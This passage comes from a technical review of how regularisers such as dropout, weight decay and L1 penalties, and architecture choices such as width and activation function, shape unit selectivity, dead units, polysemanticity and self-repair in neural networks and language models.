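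It is also unclear how closely the two methods were matched in sparsity. Roy and colleagues report a sparsity of 99.5–99.6% for L1 and 90% for Top-k, and partly attribute the extra dead units to this gap. But the 90% is the reduction from 500 active units to 50. With 50 of all 8,192 units active, sparsity is 99.4%. If the L1 figure is a share of all units, L1 left 33 to 41 active, and the two methods were much closer in sparsity than the paper suggests.

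A bigger problem is that the definition of a specialised unit excludes some of the clearest local codes. As in the earlier ten-class example, a unit that switches on for exactly one of ten equally common colours carries only 0.47 bits, so it fails the test even though its meaning is obvious. A unit active on 0.6% of images, the average under Top-k, can carry only about 0.02 bits about the colour. The count is therefore biased towards units that are often active, and any method that makes units respond more narrowly can lower the count.

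This makes the phrase "catastrophic interpretability collapse" in the paper's title hard to justify. The high rate of dead units is a solid finding for this setup, since it varied little between seeds on Shapes3D. For Top-k, it also persisted under different cut-offs for "dead" and after 100 more epochs of training. But both methods reconstructed the images equally well, with an error of 0.017 on dSprites and about 0.04 on Shapes3D. Dead units also aren't misleading, and a dictionary of 8,192 units may simply have many more than it needs for scenes with six factors.

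Roy and colleagues also conclude that the collapse is intrinsic to sparsification. They got these rates even though they tried to revive dead units by raising their constants and restarting some of them. However, Cetin and colleagues removed almost all dead units from a language model in which 99.5% of units were inactive on an average token. The networks differ in many ways, but this result shows that extreme sparsity does not always produce dead units.

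### A task in which sparse units found the right variables

Very sparse activations can recover meaningful variables when the task has the right structure. *SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) trained networks to read three to six different digits arranged in a rough circle in a noisy image. The correct output lists the digits counterclockwise, starting with the smallest. A middle layer has ten feature maps and is trained without direct labels for the digits or their positions.

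This layer applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-t)$ instead of an L1 penalty. The training procedure keeps adjusting the threshold $t$ so that only a chosen share of activations exceed it. The share starts high and falls by a quarter each time accuracy on held-out images passes a target. With 100 × 100 positions and ten maps, the layer has 100,000 activations. An image contains 4.5 digits on average, so with one activation per digit, only 0.0045% are active.

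At very low densities, each map came to mark the positions of one kind of digit. Gupta and colleagues trained nine networks on this task and nine on each of two others, reading mathematical formulas from images and spoken digits from audio. On average, the networks missed, invented or mixed up fewer than 10% of the variables, except that those reading formulas often missed fraction bars, parentheses and plus signs, which they could infer from the other symbols.

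When the extreme sparsity was relaxed to allow two or three times as many activations through, the networks confused different variables substantially more often, although their final answers were more accurate. The number of available combinations may explain this. With one active entry per digit, the choice among ten maps has to identify the digit, so a map shared by 3 and 7 would cause errors unless the size of the activation distinguished them. With two active entries per digit, the network can choose among 45 pairs of maps, so single maps no longer need a fixed meaning.

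Gupta and colleagues prove that, under the following conditions, a network with few errors in its output must also have few errors in these intermediate variables:

- Each variable depends only on a small window of the input, and the variables are far enough apart that their windows don't interfere.
- The layer has the same average density of active entries as the true variables.
- The variables contain everything in the input that helps to predict the output.
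- Changing or removing a single variable changes the correct output often enough.

Some of the paper's own tasks break the spacing rule, so the conditions are stricter than necessary. On a real genetics problem that does not meet them, predicting where cells cut and rejoin RNA, the method did better than chance but did not identify the variables precisely. Ordinary language has no obvious list of separate local variables whose density an engineer could match, so the method's success is weak evidence about L1 penalties in language models.

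### Two features on one unit

An L1 penalty can leave a unit with two unrelated meanings even when the network has plenty of units. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from the random starting weights.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary version of the work, explains the process with a small autoencoder that has $n$ features and $m \ge n$ linear hidden units. A vector $W_i$ holds the weights that connect feature $i$ to the hidden units, and the network uses the same weights to reconstruct the feature. Only one feature is present at a time. When it is feature $i$, the output for feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)$. The network therefore reconstructs its input exactly if every vector has length 1 and no two vectors have a positive dot product.

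Consider one feature by itself. Up to constant factors, the reconstruction loss makes each of its weights $w_k$ grow at a rate of $(1-\|W_i\|^2)\,|w_k|$, while the L1 penalty shrinks every non-zero weight at the same rate $\lambda$. A weight grows only if

$$|w_k| > \frac{\lambda}{1-\|W_i\|^2}.$$

Only large weights exceed this threshold. Once the vector's length has settled, the threshold equals $\sum_k w_k^2 / \sum_k |w_k|$, which lies between the smallest and largest non-zero weights unless they are all equal. For weights of 0.8 and 0.6, it is $1/1.4 \approx 0.71$, so the 0.8 weight grows and the 0.6 weight shrinks. The gap widens until a single unit represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

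Because the starting weights are random, each of the $m$ units is equally likely to win a given feature. Two particular features therefore pick the same unit with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

Four features form six pairs, so with eight units the expected number of collisions is $6/8 = 0.75$. The chance of no collision is $\frac{8}{8}\cdot\frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{6}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{8}$, or 41%, so a collision is more likely than not, even though four units would be enough to give each feature its own.

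What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights. If both are positive, each feature also triggers the other's output. This error shrinks both weights until at least one feature loses the unit and has to use another. If one weight is 1 and the other is −1, the product is −1 and the output ReLU turns it into zero. There is no error, so nothing pushes the features apart and the unit keeps both. About half of all collisions are of this harmless kind. For 100 features, the expected numbers are:

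| Units | Collisions | Collisions with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | about 25 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | about 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | about 0.25 |

Avoiding polysemantic units by making the layer wider would thus take roughly as many units as the square of the number of features. In the experiments, the number of polysemantic units followed this trend. (The count is only approximate in narrow layers, where several pairs can share a unit and features that lose one unit can collide again on another.)

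The opposite signs are possible only because the hidden units are linear. A ReLU unit has no negative activations, so two features would need another way to share it safely, such as never appearing in the same context. A reader of the preliminary report objected that the result depends on features never occurring together. If both features of a shared unit are present, their activations of 1 and −1 cancel, and the network misses both. The reader predicted that polysemantic units would become much rarer, or disappear, if features often appeared together. The researchers agreed that this needed testing, but expected most pairs of unrelated features to rarely occur together.

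Removing the L1 penalty would make the units in this model much harder to interpret. Without it, nothing ties features to individual units, and every unit responds at least slightly to every feature. The penalty reduces this to one unit per feature and at most two features per unit, though some units still have two meanings. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the units can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

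Features that occur together create a different problem for sparse autoencoders. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that units become polysemantic when features are often present at the same time, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present in 90% of inputs occur together in 81% of them. The L1 penalty may be one reason. If two features of strength 1 lie at right angles and each has its own unit, an input with both has a total activation of 2. A single unit that points halfway between them can represent the same input with an activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The penalty on that input is therefore lower with a unit for the combination, even if a person would describe the two features separately.

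The remedy for a polysemantic unit depends on its cause. A layer with too few dimensions needs more units, but a small change might be enough when two features share a unit by chance. One such change, so far only proposed in the preliminary report, is to copy the shared unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and train further, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

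### Reliance on the surviving units

If an L1 penalty leaves a network with fewer active units for the same task, the network should depend more on each of them. This prediction has not yet been shown to hold for networks trained with the penalty. The sparsity and dead-unit results describe only which units are active.

The size of the effect would depend on the test. Suppose all active units contribute equally to a layer's output. Removing a random 10% of the layer's units then removes 10% of its output on average, whether 911 units are active or 29. But the standard deviation of this loss is about 1% of the output with 911 active units and 5.6% with 29, so the sparse layer is more likely to lose a large part of its output on some tokens. Removing one active unit removes about 0.1% of the output in the dense layer and 3.4% in the sparse one. Since a living unit in the sparse layer is active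 on only about 0.7% of tokens, an average over all text could hide most of the damage from removing it, as overall accuracy did for the bed unit in the scene classifier.

In the closest direct test, Gupta and colleagues swapped one variable for another in the sparse layer, for instance by turning every 3 into a 2. The output changed exactly as expected in 99.3% of cases for the digit circles, 93.4% for the spoken digits and 86.1% for the formulas, so these networks relied on individual feature maps. But their sparsity came from a threshold, and the experiment did not compare them with denser networks, so we can't tell from it how much an L1 penalty increases that reliance. Measuring that would require ablating units in networks of equal accuracy trained with and without the penalty, and reporting the damage separately for the inputs on which each unit is active.

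## How much is due to training choices and how much to architecture?

Training the same network with and without a penalty can show that the penalty matters, but not how much it matters compared with the network's architecture or task. To compare the effects of the regulariser and the architecture, researchers can vary each separately or both together. Most experiments on dropout, weight decay and L1 penalties varied only the regulariser, and few varied both.

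### Why the effects don't simply add up

Varying both matters because the effects can depend on each other. Suppose a network copies a feature only if dropout makes copies useful and the layer has spare units:

| | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 1 copy | 1 copy |
| With dropout | 1 copy | 4 copies |

The three extra copies appear only when a wide layer is trained with dropout, so they can't be divided into a share due to dropout and a share due to width. Dropout would seem to have no effect if tested only on narrow layers, as would width if tested only without dropout.

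Bereska and colleagues tested ten dropout rates at each of four widths in their parity networks and found that dropout removed far more features from narrow networks than from wide ones. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because at a dropout rate of 0.9, a layer of 16 units has an average of 1.6 left at each training step, while a layer of 128 has 12.8. Changing the dropout rate therefore changes the number of units active during training even when the architecture is fixed. Casper and colleagues varied both width and regularisation in their AlexNets. Width had a large effect on the number of redundant units, and the regularisers changed that trend only modestly.

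Dropout could also look like a minor or a major influence depending on which rates an experimenter tries. In the small networks studied by Gale and colleagues, a dropout rate of 50% raised the number of local codes by 12%, but a rate of 90% quadrupled it.

Batch normalisation is hard to place on either side. It adds a layer with its own trainable numbers, which makes it look like architecture. But once training is over, the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ that it uses are constants, and

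$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta \;=\; \Big(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,w\Big)\cdot x \;+\; \Big(\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. The right-hand side is an ordinary unit with different weights and a different constant, so an engineer can delete the normalisation step from the finished network without changing any output. Its influence on the code must come from training. There, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the other images in the batch, which adds noise, and the size of the incoming weights stops mattering, which changes what weight decay does. The lower selectivity and reliance in networks with batch normalisation could come from any of these changes.

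### Why single units are special directions

One feature of the architecture affects every measurement of single units, which is that the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. A ReLU multiplies its input sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 if it is negative:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \mathrm{step}(z)\,z .$$

A ReLU layer is a linear layer that sets each unit's negative values to zero. This operation isn't applied directly to directions that combine several units, so if a network needs a signal that is positive for beds and exactly zero otherwise, the simplest way to get it is to put it on one unit. In a purely linear layer, the network could use any rotated set of directions equally well.

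Zhou and colleagues tested whether trained image classifiers favour the unit axes. They removed one random direction from a layer's activations by applying a random rotation, setting one rotated coordinate to zero and rotating back. Rotating there and back changes nothing by itself, so any damage comes from the removal. They compared the loss of accuracy on the worst-hit class with the loss from removing a single unit.

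If class information were no more aligned with single units than with random directions, removing a unit would do about as much damage as removing a random direction. Removing a unit should do much more damage if single units carry the information. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction of length 1 has an average squared component of 1/256 along any given unit. When only one unit is active, removing such a direction lowers that unit's activation by about 0.4% on average, while ablating the unit removes all of it.

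In both networks tested, AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing units reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing random directions did. The removals were made in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer (conv5) and ResNet-18's last group of layers. Removing units also reduced overall accuracy more, but only very slightly. Class information therefore lines up with units in these networks, although a network could still hold some of it in combinations of units that neither test would remove.

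Dropout is an unlikely cause of this alignment, because the baseline AlexNet had none in conv5 and adding it there reduced the worst-class losses. The ReLU is a more plausible cause, but the experiment compared directions within trained networks, not networks with different activation functions. Training can also change unit selectivity a lot within a fixed architecture. Leavitt and Morcos reduced the average selectivity of ResNet-18 to a third with no significant change in accuracy.

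### Width, activation function and task

Gale and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on architecture and data, because they changed one property at a time in the small networks they used to study dropout and averaged results over at least ten networks per setting. All the networks reached full accuracy, so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in the number of local codes, though they might in many of the experiments on regularisers.

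The number of local codes rose as the hidden layer widened to about 1,000 units, then fell. Local codes made up the largest share of the layer at 500 units. The peak seems fairly flat, because the curves that Gale and colleagues fitted in a later experiment start at about 20 local codes for both 500 and 1,000 units. Doubling the width therefore halved the share of local codes, from about 4% to 2%.

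Their explanation is that local codes use a layer's capacity efficiently but are harder to learn, so a very wide layer doesn't need them. This may not contradict the idea that a wide layer has more room for local copies, because they varied the width without dropout, when a network gains little from copies. Extra width might reduce the number of local codes in networks trained without dropout and increase it under heavy dropout.

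Replacing sigmoid units with ReLUs produced slightly more local codes and moved the peak to a narrower layer. This comparison is less well controlled because ReLU networks learn faster but were trained for the same number of epochs, and longer training produces more local codes. ReLU activations also have no upper limit, so a ReLU unit can reach the fixed 0.05 gap required by the test for local codes just by having larger weights.

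The structure of the inputs had a larger effect. In the standard data, a third of the bits outside a class's block were on at random. When only a ninth of them were on, many more local codes appeared. The classes are easier to tell apart in that case:

| Share of other bits switched on | Average difference within a class | Average difference between classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 89 bits | 168 bits |
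| 1/3 | 200 bits | 244 bits |

Local codes were also more common with fewer training examples per class. Gale and colleagues suggest that a shortcut for the whole class is more efficient to learn when there are few examples.

Damaging the shortcut instead reduced the number of local codes. In layers of 500 units, the number followed the fitted curve $20.6 - 30.7\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the share of the class's block that was randomly switched off. At $P=0.1$ this gives about 11, so noise in a tenth of the block roughly halves the number, whereas dropping out half of the hidden units increased it by 12%. Amounts of data noise and dropout can't be matched exactly, but in this task a modest change in the data had a larger effect than ordinary amounts of dropout.

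Switching to a one-hot output, which has one unit per class, had the largest effect and almost eliminated local codes in the hidden layer. Gale and colleagues had chosen output patterns with 25 of 50 bits on because they worried that a one-hot output would encourage local codes. They propose that a network benefits from a few local codes and has less need to create them if the output already supplies them. Another possible reason is that a hidden unit that detects one class is more useful when that class has to switch on 25 outputs instead of one.

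Image classifiers usually have one output per class, so Gale and colleagues expected few local codes in the last hidden layer. They later found none in the upper layers of AlexNet, which is consistent with this expectation, although using so many photographs made the test much stricter.

### Learning speed and shared units

These experiments show that the task matters, but they don't explain why training ends up with one code when several would work. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) study ReLU networks trained without a regulariser and argue that the networks learn whichever arrangement reduces the loss fastest.

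To show this, they replace the ReLU network with a linear network that has fixed switches, so that each path through it is on for some inputs and off for others. If the switches match those of the ReLU network, the two produce the same outputs throughout training, and the linear version is simple enough to solve. For a path through one hidden layer, with two equal weights whose product is $u$, learning follows

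$$\tau\,\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(S - D\,u),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale, $S$ measures how strongly the path's inputs predict the correct output, and $D$ measures the strength of the inputs themselves. Small weights grow exponentially at a rate proportional to $S$, so paths with a larger $S$ get ahead early. Since $S$ is an average over the whole dataset and counts zero for inputs where the path is off, a path that is on more often learns faster, provided that its inputs agree about the output.

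Jarvis and colleagues first apply this to four examples. The inputs $(1, 1, \Delta)$ and $(-1, -1, \Delta)$ need an output of 1, and $(1, -1, -\Delta)$ and $(-1, 1, -\Delta)$ need an output of −1. Each unit can respond either to one example or to both examples with the same output. A unit that responds to both can use only the third number, because the first two cancel out across the two examples, so $S = \Delta/2$. A unit that responds to one can use all three numbers but is on for a quarter of the data, so $S = \sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$.

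| $\Delta$ | Shared unit | Dedicated unit | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | dedicated |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | shared |

The switch between dedicated and shared units happens at $\Delta=\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.82$. In simulations, ReLU networks with 128 hidden units learned at the speed of the faster arrangement on both sides of this point. The architecture and training method stayed the same, so the value of $\Delta$, a single property of the data, was enough to determine whether units were dedicated or shared.

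In the main task, the network receives an object and one of three contexts and has to list the object's properties, some of which apply in every context and others in only one. The units fell into four groups. One group was always on, and each of the other three was on in two of the three contexts. No unit was specific to a single context, though an engineer might expect one group of units per context. This pattern is called mixed selectivity because each unit responds to several conditions.

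A simplified example shows how such units can produce a property that should be 1 in context 1 and 0 elsewhere:

| Units | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| On in contexts 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| On in contexts 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| On in contexts 2 and 3 | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This code is distributed but not redundant. Removing the units for contexts 1 and 2 changes the totals to 2/3, −1/3 and 0, so two of the three answers are wrong. Jarvis and colleagues also note that the groups correct each other's errors and that upsetting the balance between them causes mistakes.

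Sharing increased with the number of contexts. With four or five contexts, every group of units except the common one was active in all but one context. If we treat contexts as classes and assume that a unit is equally active whenever it is on, a unit in one of these groups has a selectivity index of $1/(2C-3)$ with $C$ contexts, which is 0.33 for three contexts and 0.14 for five. The pattern persisted when a second hidden layer was added, although the first layer then acted as a purely linear one and training runs varied more.

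For three contexts and one hidden layer, Jarvis and colleagues prove that this arrangement is the only one that matches the ReLU network's learning curve, and that it learns fastest, though the last step of the proof compares two remaining candidates by simulation. The result depends on a neatly structured task, small starting weights and no regularisation, and the method is informative only when a few groups of units describe the whole network. Still, it shows that a network can learn distributed codes without dropout or any penalty. It also suggests that learning speed might decide between solutions that weight decay penalises equally, since training could reach one of them sooner.

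### Backup heads in language models

Language models can be used to test a more specific claim, that networks contain spare components because dropout trained them to work with parts missing. These components are mostly attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Heads are larger than single units, but the same questions about redundancy apply. Each head adds its output to a vector that all later layers take as input, and the final value of this vector determines a score, or logit, for every possible next word.

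*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, picks the right name to finish a sentence like "Anna and Tom were at the park, and Tom gave a ball to". The model favoured the correct name over the other one in 99.3% of cases. A few "name mover" heads copy the name to the output. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names, other heads that normally do not copy the name, which they called "backup name mover" heads, began to do so.

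*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wang and colleagues suggested dropout was responsible for the backup behavior. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives GPT-2's dropout rate as 10%.

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In many cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the logit that the replacement should have removed.

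They conclude that finding self-repair in a model trained without dropout disproves the dropout hypothesis. The finding shows that a model can develop self-repair without dropout, but not that dropout played no part in GPT-2. GPT-2 is a different model and could have developed self-repair for a different reason, and the evidence there concerned single heads on a different task.

### How much of self-repair is redundancy?

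The 70% also doesn't measure how many spare copies the model has. McGrath and colleagues found that some later feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the most likely word, and lower it less when the attention layer that raised it is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct word's logit and a later layer then subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The model seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although no other component has taken over the head's job. In the 32-layer model, attention accounted for more of the response after early ablations, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from this reduced subtraction.

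*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

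Part of the repair comes from the architecture alone. Before computing the logits, these models divide the final vector by a factor $N$ that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor $N'$ and everything that remains gets larger. The change in the logit is

$$\Big(\frac{N}{N'}-1\Big)\times\text{logit} \;+\; \frac{N}{N'}\times(\text{change in the head's direct contribution}).$$

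If the original logit is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The logit falls by less than half of the expected 0.5, even though no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in a small Pythia model, on the words where that head mattered most. It was above 1 on 91% of these words when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, but they consider this only a rough guide.

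Small sets of hidden units also helped compensate for a removed attention head. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 hidden units per feed-forward layer, the single most helpful unit in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. Many of these units normally counteracted the head and did so less when it was removed, like the subtracting layer in the example above. In a small Pythia model, no unit was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the words examined, so there was no fixed set of repair units.

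Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that stops the others. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. This fits their observation that GPT-2's backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, even when no head has been removed. On this view, the backups are working components with overlapping abilities, which could arise because all layers read from and write to the same vector. True backups may still exist, however. The idea also doesn't cover every head, since they noticed no such repair for some basic ones, such as those that look at the previous word.

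### Does dropout add redundancy to language models?

Testing whether dropout adds to this redundancy requires models that differ only in dropout. Liu and colleagues trained such models, using BERT and two sizes of Pythia, with dropout rates of 0, 10% or 30%. The models without dropout predicted text better and did better on the follow-up tests of language ability, even compared with models that used dropout only in the first 35% of training. Large language models are usually trained on each text only once and overfit little, so they gain little from dropout, and most developers no longer use it. Any redundancy in large models trained without dropout must have another cause.

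Liu and colleagues then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method, MEND, turns the gradient for a new fact into a change of the weights. It succeeded slightly more often in models trained without dropout, and the difference was statistically clear over five random seeds. Dropout made no significant difference with another method, ReFT, which changes the activations instead. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, and that an editing method has to change all of them.

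Facts were easier to edit in BERT models trained without dropout. This is good evidence that dropout changes something about how BERT stores facts, but weak evidence that it makes BERT store redundant copies of them. The comparison did not include a search for such copies, and a fact spread over many units would also be hard to edit. The models without dropout were also better language models, which might make them easier to edit for other reasons.

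A recent finding suggests that dropout could even reduce some kinds of self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that in five of seven families of language models, each layer partly cancels the previous layer's output. The outputs of neighbouring layers have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated and −1 exactly opposite. Training produces this pattern, since in one OLMo model it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. A layer also cancels more when the previous layer's output is larger, so ablating a layer should reduce the cancellation by the next one, and the model will seem to repair itself.

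GPT-2 and Phi, the two families without the pattern, are also the ones the paper describes as having dropout after their attention and feed-forward layers. The dropout penalty from the one-output network may explain why, because it grows with the sum of squared contributions and so discourages cancellation. For an output of 0.6, that sum is $0.6^2 = 0.36$ if one component supplies all of it, but $1^2 + 0.4^2 = 1.16$ if one component contributes 1 and another contributes $-0.4$. But these two families differ from the other five in many other ways, and no one has trained the same model with and without dropout to see whether the cancellation disappears.

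Models trained without dropout repair some of the damage from ablation, partly because other components take over, so dropout is not necessary for redundancy. In small networks, direct measurements show that dropout increases redundancy, as Proca and colleagues found for pairs of hidden units. In language models, the only evidence for this is the editing results. Liu and colleagues had suitable pairs of models but did not ablate them. Self-repair would be an unreliable measure of redundancy unless the effect of backup components were separated from the effects of normalisation and reduced cancellation.

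### The factors side by side

The experiments measured different properties, so their effects do not fit on one scale:

| Factor | What varied | What changed | How well controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, small networks | Rate from 0 to 90% (Gale and colleagues) | Local codes: fewer at 20%, slightly more at 50%, four times as many at 90% | Well, with over 200 networks per rate, but on one artificial task |
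| Dropout and width | Ten rates and four widths (Bereska and colleagues) | Effective features: fewer with dropout, mostly in narrow networks | Crossed design, but accuracy fell too |
| Dropout, BERT | With and without (Liu and colleagues) | Ease of editing: lower with one method, unchanged with another | Well for dropout, but only indirect evidence about redundancy |
| Dropout, model families | GPT-2 and Phi against five others (Patrawala and colleagues) | Cancellation between layers: absent in the two families with dropout | Poorly, since the families differ in many ways |
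| Weight decay | Eleven strengths (Park) | Selectivity and sparsity: lower | Poorly, since accuracy fell too |
| L1 activation penalty | Eight strengths (Cetin and colleagues) | Active units: far fewer | Well, but without a measure of selectivity |
| Selectivity penalty | Strength of the penalty (Leavitt and Morcos) | Class selectivity: much lower at similar accuracy | Well, though it also changed other properties |
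| Batch normalisation | With and without (Morcos and colleagues) | Selectivity and reliance on single directions: lower | Partly, since it changes training in several ways |
| Unit axes | Removing units or random directions (Zhou and colleagues) | Worst-class loss: larger for units | Well within each network, but without other activation functions |
| Hidden width | Number of units (Gale and colleagues) | Local codes: rise, then fall | Well, but only without dropout |
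| Activation function | Sigmoid or ReLU (Gale and colleagues) | Local codes: slightly more with ReLU | Poorly, since ReLU networks learn faster |
| Input structure | Noise in the bits a class shares (Gale and colleagues) | Local codes: about half as many with 10% noise | Well, on one artificial task |
| Output code | Patterns of 50 bits or one output per class (Gale and colleagues) | Local codes: almost none with one output per class | Fairly well, though the number of outputs also changed |
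| Number of contexts | Three to five (Jarvis and colleagues) | Contexts per unit: more | Well, with theory and simulation in agreement, but without regularisers |
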